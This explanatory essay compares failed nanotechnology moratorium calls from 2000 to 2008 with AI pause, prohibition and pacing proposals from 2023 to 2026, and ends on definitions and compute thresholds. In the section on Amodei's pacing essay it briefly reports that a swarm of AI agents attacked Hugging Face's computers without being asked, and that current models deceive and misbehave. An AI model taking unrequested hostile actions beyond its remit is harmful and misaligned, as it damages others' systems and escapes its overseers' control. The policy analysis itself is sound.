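# What the failed nanotechnology moratorium calls suggest for AI pause proposals

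## What were the nanotechnology moratorium calls, and in what sense did they fail?

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Between 2000 and 2008, a well-known computer scientist and several campaign groups called for a worldwide halt to all or part of the field. The campaigners mostly wanted a moratorium, which is a halt to a defined activity until a set date or until some condition is met. The computer scientist wanted relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research for good because the knowledge itself is too dangerous. No government agreed to either. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter similarly asked artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and no laboratory did. The nanotechnology episode is old enough for its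 outcome to be known, so it can be compared with the newer one.

### One word, two technologies

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by Britain's national academies for science and engineering, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, gives the width of a human hair as about 80,000 nanometres and that of a red blood cell as about 7,000. Materials can behave differently below 100 nanometres for two reasons. A given mass of a substance has far more surface as tiny particles, and chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is inert in lumps may react readily as a fine powder. Quantum effects also begin to alter how a material conducts electricity or absorbs light.

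Companies were selling such nanomaterials by the ton, as ordinary industrial products, before anyone asked for a halt. Sunscreen makers bought nanoparticles of zinc oxide and titanium dioxide because they block ultraviolet light. ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002), which contained the first of the campaigners' demands, reported that one Illinois firm, Nanophase, shipped more than 250 tons of the zinc oxide in a year. A French company was putting carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of pure carbon, into tennis racquets.

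Molecular manufacturing was a separate idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s in his book *Engines of Creation*. He envisioned tiny machines called assemblers that would cheaply build products of any design atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Nobody has ever built an assembler. The two British academies found no evidence that self-replicating mechanical nanomachines would arrive in the foreseeable future, and none of the industry representatives they spoke to had raised the subject.

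Grey goo is an imagined disaster in which self-copying nanomachines escape control and consume living matter. It would require molecular manufacturing and is unrelated to the nanoparticles in sunscreen.

The campaigners themselves saw that the term was a problem. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) called nanotechnology "a slippery and ambiguous term" and warned that it covered both particles already in cosmetics and engineering feats not yet possible. Someone who feared grey goo and someone who worried about particles in face cream could both call for a halt to "nanotechnology" while wanting to stop almost entirely different activities.

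### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) treated nanotechnology as one of three dangers, alongside genetic engineering and robotics. Much of the essay is about intelligent machines, which he thought might be possible by 2030, so the best-known early call to give up nanotechnology was also about AI.

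Joy started by comparing the newer technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb took rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. He thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or single people. Self-replication made this worse, because a machine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger but rejected them. He ruled out colonising space because he thought it would leave most people behind. He also rejected Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive nanomachines, because it might attack the biosphere itself.

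The remaining option was relinquishment, in which people would limit the most dangerous technologies by choosing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. His model was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 then extended the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons to other states. He admitted that the new case would be harder, because inspectors have more difficulty when forbidden work resembles permitted work, and these technologies did not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He expected verification (checking that the parties to an agreement keep it) to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, including access to companies' trade secrets, as well as an oath for scientists and a willingness among them to blow the whistle.

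Joy's urgency about nanotechnology rested on less evidence than his essay's tone suggests. Around 1990, conversations with physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. From this he concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that could build other machines, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". That conclusion went well beyond the evidence, since a working molecular switch doesn't show that such machines can be built.

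He also didn't say which experiments should stop, who would decide, or when the restriction would begin, so the essay gave governments no specific measure to enact. He immediately asked only for a wider discussion, and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject in connection with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have met to discuss arms control since 1957.

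### The ETC Group's shifting demand

Two years later, the ETC Group made the first call that a government could have put into law, and it had a different target. The group, a campaigning organisation based in Winnipeg, Canada, was known for opposing genetically modified crops. *No Small Matter!*, dated May/June 2002, called on the heads of state about to meet at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg to declare "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and begin a worldwide evaluation of the technology's effects on health, society and the environment. The group also wanted a legally binding convention for evaluating new technologies in general.

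The group explicitly set grey goo aside. It pointed out that no self-replicating machine of any size existed, and that while a few people debated that distant danger, hardly anyone was tracking the materials already on sale. It was complaining about a gap in regulation, and sunscreen was a good example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved titanium dioxide for sunscreens as an opaque sunblock, but at the nanoscale it is transparent. A panel decided that the transparent form was a grade of the existing ingredient, not a new one, and dropped opacity from the definition. Manufacturers were thus selling the particles for properties that the larger form lacked, while regulators relied on the approval of the larger form. The evidence of actual harm was thin at this stage, and the group's case relied more on the absence of testing than on injuries.

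The two earliest calls barely overlap. Joy wanted to restrict research because he feared machines that did not exist. The ETC Group wanted to stop commercial production of materials already being made, and its 2002 call did not cover laboratory research.

The group dropped that restraint in January 2003, when *The Big Down* repeated its demand about commercial production and added that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. The group based its reasoning on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act to prevent harm before science has established it, and that the promoters of a technology must show it is safe. But "broad societal understanding" is hard to use as a condition for lifting a halt, because the group named no body that could declare it met. A trade journal, Semiconductor Digest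 (2003), reported that the group was proposing a shutdown of all research and development on molecular manufacturing, and that nanotechnology officials thought the paper raised important questions but called its recommendations misguided.

By April the demand had grown again. The release for ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) called for a mandatory moratorium on synthetic nanomaterials "being manufactured in the laboratory and in some cases commercialized" without safety testing. That phrase could mean small-scale production by firms, or it could include every university chemist who makes a nanotube. In a summary of the same paper, the ETC Group appealed to scientists for support, warning that without it the technology's future "could be irreparably damaged". This was an odd appeal, since the moratorium might have covered their own lab work. By mid-2004 the group was proposing a more usable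 end point, with the halt lasting until governments adopted best practices for research.

Another undated statement of the ETC Group's position combines a moratorium on releasing nanomaterials into the environment or using them commercially with bans on self-assembling nanomaterials and on nanoscale patents. Chemists use "self-assembly" to mean molecules arranging themselves into a structure because of their natural properties, although the term sounds like grey goo. The British academies gave the crystals grown by the semiconductor industry as an everyday example. Read literally, the ban would have covered a good deal of ordinary manufacturing.

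### From the whole field to the bathroom shelf

The environmental organisation Friends of the Earth took a narrower line from 2006, starting with one class of goods in Miller's *Nanomaterials, Sunscreens and Cosmetics* (2006), a report for its Australian and US branches. In a letter reproduced in Nanobot's *Friends of the Earth releases nanotox report* (2006), the organisation conceded that the risks of nanoscale ingredients "remain poorly studied and poorly understood", but held that the few existing toxicity studies pointed to possible harm. It said that the report called for a moratorium.

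In the same month, Friends of the Earth and the International Center for Technology Assessment, a Washington advocacy group, petitioned the FDA to monitor and regulate such products better. Their lawyer, George Kimbrell, said they would sue if the agency did not change its approach within 180 days, according to *Groups challenge FDA on nanoparticles* (2006). The petitioners put pressure on a single agency that already had legal authority over the products, whereas the ETC Group had appealed to a summit of heads of state, who could ignore it without consequence.

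In August 2007 Friends of the Earth followed with a 13-page report on sunscreens alone. According to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Friends of the Earth call for moratorium on nano sunscreens* (2007), the organisation listed products free of nanoparticles and urged consumers to press manufacturers to disclose what they used. It still called for a moratorium on products containing nanoparticles, but shoppers could use the list without waiting for a government to act.

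| Call | What would stop | Would laboratory work stop? | Whom the callers addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, April 2000 | Research into knowledge judged too dangerous, in three fields | Yes, permanently | Scientists and the public at large |
| ETC Group, mid-2002 | Commercial production of new nanomaterials | No | Heads of state at Johannesburg |
| ETC Group, January 2003 | The same, plus molecular manufacturing | Only for molecular manufacturing | Governments |
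| ETC Group, April 2003 | Untested synthetic nanomaterials, made or sold | Apparently yes | Governments, with an appeal to scientists |
| Friends of the Earth, 2006–2007 | Products containing nanoparticles, chiefly sunscreens and cosmetics | No | The FDA, manufacturers and consumers |

### The academies' answer

The fullest official reply came from Britain. In June 2003, two months after the ETC Group's broadest demand, the UK government asked the two academies for an independent study, commissioned by the science minister, Lord Sainsbury (Hansard, 2005). The working group was mostly scientists and engineers, but included a philosopher, the chair of the National Consumer Council and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt. It published its conclusions on 29 July 2004.

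The academies wrote that "we see no case for the moratorium which some have advocated". They were referring to the broad version, which covered both laboratory and commercial production. They found that nearly all the health concerns related to manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are free, meaning not fixed inside another material. People were exposed to these only in certain workplaces, including university laboratories, and through a small number of cosmetics. Nanotubes fixed in a composite were unlikely to be released. Much of the field, including the fine features on computer chips, raised no new health risks, and a general halt would have stopped that work too.

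The refusal held only "given appropriate regulation and research", and the academies' 21 recommendations spelled out what they meant by that. They wanted industry and laboratories to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible, and to treat them in waste as if they were hazardous. They wanted regulators to class a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, which would trigger fresh safety tests and close the gap the ETC Group had complained of in the titanium dioxide case. They also wanted a scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients fully before they were used in consumer products, and asked the government to prohibit the use of free nanoparticles for cleaning up polluted land and groundwater until research had shown that the likely benefits outweighed the risks.

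A moratorium is a ban on a defined activity until a stated condition holds, whatever it is called. The academies had rejected a general moratorium and recommended a small one. Some campaigners, including Corporate Watch (2004), a British group critical of big business, argued that the academies' advice on consumer products also amounted to a moratorium on new nanoparticle products until regulations were in place. This is partly right, because European rules at the time let manufacturers sell most cosmetic ingredients without prior approval, and the academies wanted to end that for nanoparticles. But approval would have come ingredient by ingredient, and titanium dioxide already had a favourable opinion. For zinc oxide, where the committee lacked the data to decide, the academies asked manufacturers to supply the missing information and publish their safety methods, without asking anyone to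 withdraw sunscreen from sale.

The ETC Group (2004) welcomed the academies' concern about safety but disputed their treatment of self-replication. The group argued that the academies had dismissed the problem by treating genetic modification as a separate field, even though nanotechnology and biotechnology were already merging to produce hybrids of machine and organism. The academies' finding covered only mechanical self-replicating machines, so the two sides were partly talking about different things.

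### What "failed" means

The calls failed in the sense that no state adopted a general moratorium on nanotechnology or nanomaterials, and none gave up the research as Joy had urged. But the academies' advice shows that a government could reject a general moratorium and still restrict particular uses, and some rules on nanomaterials followed in later years.

Public funding for nanotechnology also kept rising. At the start of 2003 the ETC Group put government funding in the United States, Japan and Europe at about $2 billion a year, and in its news release for *The Big Down* it counted more than 30 national programmes. The budget of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US federal research, more than tripled during the years when people were calling for a halt. It grew from roughly $460 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $860 million in 2003, $1.2 billion in 2005 and more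 than $1.5 billion in 2008.

These budgets are strong evidence that Joy's call failed, since he wanted less research, and that the ETC Group's demand of April 2003 failed, if it really covered laboratories. They have little bearing on the 2002 demand, which a government could have met in full while doubling its research grants. The evidence that it failed is that companies kept making and selling the particles. Molecular manufacturing did not happen even though no state forbade it, so a ban on it would have had very little to stop.

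A refusal also doesn't show that a demand was wrong. Ministers who are afraid of losing an industry may turn down a proposal whether or not it is sound. Whether the ETC Group was right in 2002 depends on what was then known about nanoparticles and what would have been lost by halting, and the silence of the heads of state at Johannesburg isn't evidence about either. Joy's 20-year estimate for assemblers ran out in 2020 without one being built. That counts against his urgency over nanotechnology, but it isn't why governments ignored him, since nobody could have known it in 2000.

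## What have calls to pause AI asked for since 2023, and what answer did they get?

Most people who have called for a pause in AI since 2023 have wanted to stop the training of new frontier models while leaving existing AI in use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used the term to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest.

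Developers make a model in a training run, in which specialised chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to fit it. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, and later stages shape how it behaves. "Compute" means the chips and processing involved, and engineers often measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A training run has a start, an end and an owner, so it is a more clearly defined target for a halt than "nanotechnology" was, but anyone drafting a halt must still decide which runs it covers.

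### The letter of March 2023

The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

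The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. Laboratories could keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up new regulators, track the most capable systems and large pools of compute, and make companies liable for harm caused by their AI.

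Six months was very little time for all this, particularly with the standard of proof used in criminal trials. The words "at least" allowed an extension, but the signatories did not assign anyone to decide on one or say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished when the time ran out.

In a footnote, they cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) as cases where society had already "hit pause", but they did not list nanotechnology.

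The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000 by September. Prominent signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Most of the others in the published sample were academics, but the chief executives of a few AI companies, including Stability AI and Conjecture, and a few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed.

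### The six months that followed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, OpenAI was not training it and had no plans to "for some time".

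OpenAI was arguably already doing what the signatories wanted, although "for some time" did not commit it to six months and no outsider was checking. Altman added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues, which the letter had left out. A halt on training larger models would not have affected that work.

Google was further from complying. Its next large model, Gemini, was in training at the time of its developer conference on 10 May, seven weeks into the proposed six-month pause, according to *Google IO 2023* (2023), a summary by the trade site Voicebot. Even Google could not have known for certain whether Gemini would be more powerful than GPT-4, and so covered by the pause, because a developer can't fully measure a model's abilities until the model exists.

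When the six months ran out, Axios reported that the work was "still charging ahead". Six months later, the letter's organiser, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, spending heavily on infrastructure for still larger models.

No government imposed a moratorium either, which was the letter's fallback. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and President Biden later ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. At a summit in Britain, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run. Aguirre had called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task", but by September 2023 he described the British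 summit as the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios noted that this was a softer goal than the letter's.

Altman had meanwhile signed a different text, a 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. The statement contained no request for a pause or any other measure, so the head of an AI laboratory could sign it without changing the laboratory's work.

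### Bans and long halts

Later proposals went further than a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported doing so.

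The signatories proposed a moratorium with conditions, although the word "prohibition" suggests relinquishment of the kind Bill Joy wanted in 2000. The conditions resemble the "broad societal understanding" that the ETC Group demanded for molecular manufacturing in 2003. Again no named body could declare them met, so a halt on these terms might well be permanent. The target had also changed. GPT-4 was a product people could buy, whereas nobody had built a superintelligence. Companies could have kept training models much better than GPT-4 without breaking the prohibition, provided they stopped short of superintelligence.

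In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, renewed the demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Miotti argued that governments should act immediately rather than wait for another "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe.

A different proposal, a long global halt, would stop frontier development well before superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, set out a research agenda for one in May 2025. It recommended that states first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI development and shut it down everywhere. They would then use it to halt such work until somebody knew how to do it safely, however long that took. Building the switch would not commit a government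 to a halt, so one that is unsure could still support the first half of the plan. Advocates of such an agreement accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and, as Joy had foreseen, exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

No state has agreed to a ban on superintelligence or to a long halt.

### Pacing

By the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading laboratory that makes the Claude models, was asking for something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve so that work on safety could keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Employees of frontier laboratories had issued their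 own joint statement in July.

The idea of pacing was older than the essay. The signatories of the 2023 letter had quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models, although they used it to argue for a pause.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

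The plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step straight away. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

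Amodei also said that the 2023 proposal to pause "made little sense back then". He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he thought that studying their alignment (whether an AI system does what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

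This is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about the rest of the letter. Much of what the signatories said the pause was for, such as setting up regulators, auditors and liability rules, did not require a dangerous model to examine. Two years earlier, Aguirre had also complained that even the more careful companies kept experimenting until their systems were manifestly dangerous and only then considered a pause, which he compared to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff. The disagreement is partly about how much warning there will be. Researchers can learn a lot by waiting, at little risk, if dangerous behaviour shows up in models too weak to do great harm, but waiting is a mistake if the first clear sign comes from a model that is already too strong to contain.

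Rivals received the essay more warmly than the 2023 letter. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, dates it to 12 September and recalls that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said within hours that they agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. But the public agreement did not commit anyone to a slower schedule.

### The White House Accord

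The US government already preferred voluntary arrangements before Amodei wrote. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a White House meeting with the leading companies in early August ended in a voluntary framework for frontier models. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a second voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, Huang and Amodei.

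They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
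3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

None of the accord's layers limits how fast companies train new models, how capable those models become or how much compute they use. The outside auditor resembles the evaluators in Amodei's first step, and he later wrote that the accord supported similar measures. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This is part of his second step, but they left out the other part, a limit on the rate of progress.

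The accord has no legal force, though its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Basu also reports that, on the day, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

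On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In official American usage, the new term therefore covers any chatbot already on sale, while campaigners such as Miotti use it for systems that do not yet exist. Someone who reads a demand to ban superintelligence alongside a federal accord on super intelligence could easily think both concern the same machines. The word "nanotechnology" caused similar confusion when people used it for both sunscreen and self-copying robots.

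### The five principles of November

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlined five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first principle would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally and release it, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block releases, and even internal training, where a model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would make embedded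 evaluators compulsory.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. If a company produced three such models a year, the newest one would be kept out of this research for 42 days of the year under Anthropic's rule and 180 to 270 under the proposed law. Research would continue with older models, so the delay matters most when each new model is a much better researcher than the last. The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure on laboratories to keep up with their competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

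The fifth principle is pacing itself, for which Amodei discussed two methods. A government could limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development, or block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards safer technology. Under that method, a company could move ahead sooner by improving its safeguards, while a cap on compute would slow careful and careless companies alike.

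Amodei did not want the law to replace other restraints. States could still set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but doubted the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes to get its rivals to adopt better practices by staying at the front, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If the best practices on offer are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify speeding up the field.

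In the same essay, however, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause, and only the first bears much on whether one is feasible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

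Pacing and a pause differ less than this suggests, though. A regulator that blocked a training run until the developer improved its safeguards would be imposing a small moratorium on that run. Britain's academies took a comparable position on nanotechnology in 2004. Amodei's objection is to a halt across the whole field.

Press reports have treated two Anthropic decisions as one. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was "pausing the release" of its latest model and gave the delay as six weeks. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. Separately, it held back the general release of new frontier models, with no set date, until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. These steps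 also don't bind other companies.

| Date | Demand | What would stop | Answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | Training of models above GPT-4, for at least six months | No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium |
| May 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda | Frontier development worldwide, until it is safe | No state has agreed |
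| October 2025, and Miotti in September 2026 | Prohibition of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence only | No state has agreed |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's three steps | Nothing outright; progress would slow | Rival executives expressed support; the voluntary accord of 29 September set no limit on pace |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's five principles | Individual models that lack adequate safeguards | No legislation yet |

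The last row may change. Stanton described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, but the Democrats, who have promised to make it a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing how inaction had hurt them.

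As of early December 2026, no law, treaty or agreement among companies imposes a general moratorium on AI development anywhere. Anthropic has postponed some of its work and OpenAI has briefly halted some of its training, but each company chose when to stop and can choose when to restart.

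## Can the activity to be stopped be defined?

A government that wants to halt an activity has to define it precisely enough that firms know in advance whether they would be breaking the rule. "Nanotechnology" was a poor word for this because it refers to a range of sizes. In 2004 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found that the activities under that name shared only their tiny dimensions, so they used the plural, "nanotechnologies". Their examples included memory chips with features 90 nanometres long, silver crystals in wound dressings, coatings on self-cleaning windows and materials for mobile phone batteries. Chemists had also been making polymers from nanoscale subunits for decades.

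A halt to nanotechnology, read literally, would have covered all of these. The ETC Group's 2002 demand was narrower, covering "new nanomaterials", but the European Union had no common definition of a nanomaterial until 2011.

### Where Europe drew the line

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The particles may be loose or clumped together, and they may be natural, accidental or manufactured, so welding fumes can count.

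Neither the 100-nanometre limit nor the 50% threshold came from a scientific finding. The Commission's scientific advisers reported that 100 nanometres was a common upper limit but that no evidence supported it. For the share of particles, they suggested a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15%. The Commission thought this would cover too many widespread materials and chose 50%. It also added three forms of carbon by name (fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-walled nanotubes) because some of them are thinner than 1 nanometre and would otherwise have been excluded.

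Counting particles gives a very different result from weighing them. Suppose a powder contains two grains 10 nanometres across for every grain 1,000 nanometres across, all of the same substance. Each large grain is 100 times as wide as a small one, so it has 100³, or one million, times the volume and mass. The small grains therefore make up 67% of the powder by number but only about two millionths of its mass. The powder is a nanomaterial under the European definition, which is based on the number of particles.

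In the United States, the powder might not have to be reported. A 2017 Environmental Protection Agency reporting rule exempts substances in forms with less than 1% nanoparticles by weight, and the powder contains about one five-thousandth of that. To reach 1%, it would need roughly 10,000 small grains for each large one, which would make about 99.99% of its grains nanoparticles.

The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) defended identifying nanomaterials by counting particles rather than weighing them. Weighing lets a few large particles obscure a great many small ones, since a grain 1 millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion grains of 100 nanometres. Trade associations complained that counting made the definition cover powders that industry had made for years and generally considered safe, because many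 of them have a "nano-tail", a large number of tiny grains with hardly any weight.

The complaint is weaker against the rules the Commission had in mind than it would be against a moratorium. The Commission wanted to find materials for which ordinary safety tests might be unsuitable, and it deliberately left hazard out of the definition. If the definition covers a harmless pigment, the manufacturer has to do some extra measurements under those rules, whereas a moratorium with the same definition would stop the pigment's production.

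The Commission revised the definition in June 2022. It now covers only solid particles, which leaves out the droplets in an emulsion. A material must "consist of" such particles rather than "contain" them, as the old text said, so a face cream with nanoparticles in it is not itself a nanomaterial. A general rule for very thin rods and plates of any substance replaced the list of carbon materials. The Commission also fixed the threshold at 50%, removing the option to lower it for health or environmental concerns that justified doing so. Campaign groups objected to this more than to any other change. The definition still excludes objects that have fine internal structure but are not made of particles, such as computer chips.

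The Commission had promised to review its definition of nanomaterials by December 2014 but finished seven and a half years late. Laboratories still struggle to apply the revised definition. *Two certified reference materials* (2025), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, describes measuring particle size as "a challenging task" and notes that the 2011 definition is still in use although it has been replaced.

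To adopt the ETC Group's demand in 2002, a government would have had to invent a definition without reliable ways of measuring compliance. That made the demand easier to refuse, but the lack of a definition may not be why governments refused it. They could have restricted a few named ingredients, such as nanoscale zinc oxide in cosmetics, without defining nanomaterials in general.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

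The 2023 letter had the same weakness. Garver (2023) noted in *Call for Pause in AI Development May Fall on Deaf Ears* that nobody could say precisely what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Garver that much smaller models could help someone develop dangerous pathogens. A rule covering only the most powerful general-purpose systems would miss those models.

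Nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the target of the pause differently, as models "larger than GPT-4". Engineers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. But a smaller model trained on more or better data can outperform a larger one, so a laboratory could have obeyed one version of the request while breaking the other. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so competitors could not check whether their own models were larger.

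Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary written soon after the letter, set out the questions a drafter would have to answer. Which metric would define a system's size, what would the limit be, and who would do the measuring? Would the pause also cover research into techniques that make powerful AI possible with smaller systems or less training? If it did not, companies could make the limit obsolete during the pause.

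### Counting operations

Compute thresholds answer part of this. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a training run falls under a rule, and a developer can estimate that number before the run begins. The usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

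In 2024, for example, Meta released one model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and another with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes, almost four times over | No, a little over a third of the way |

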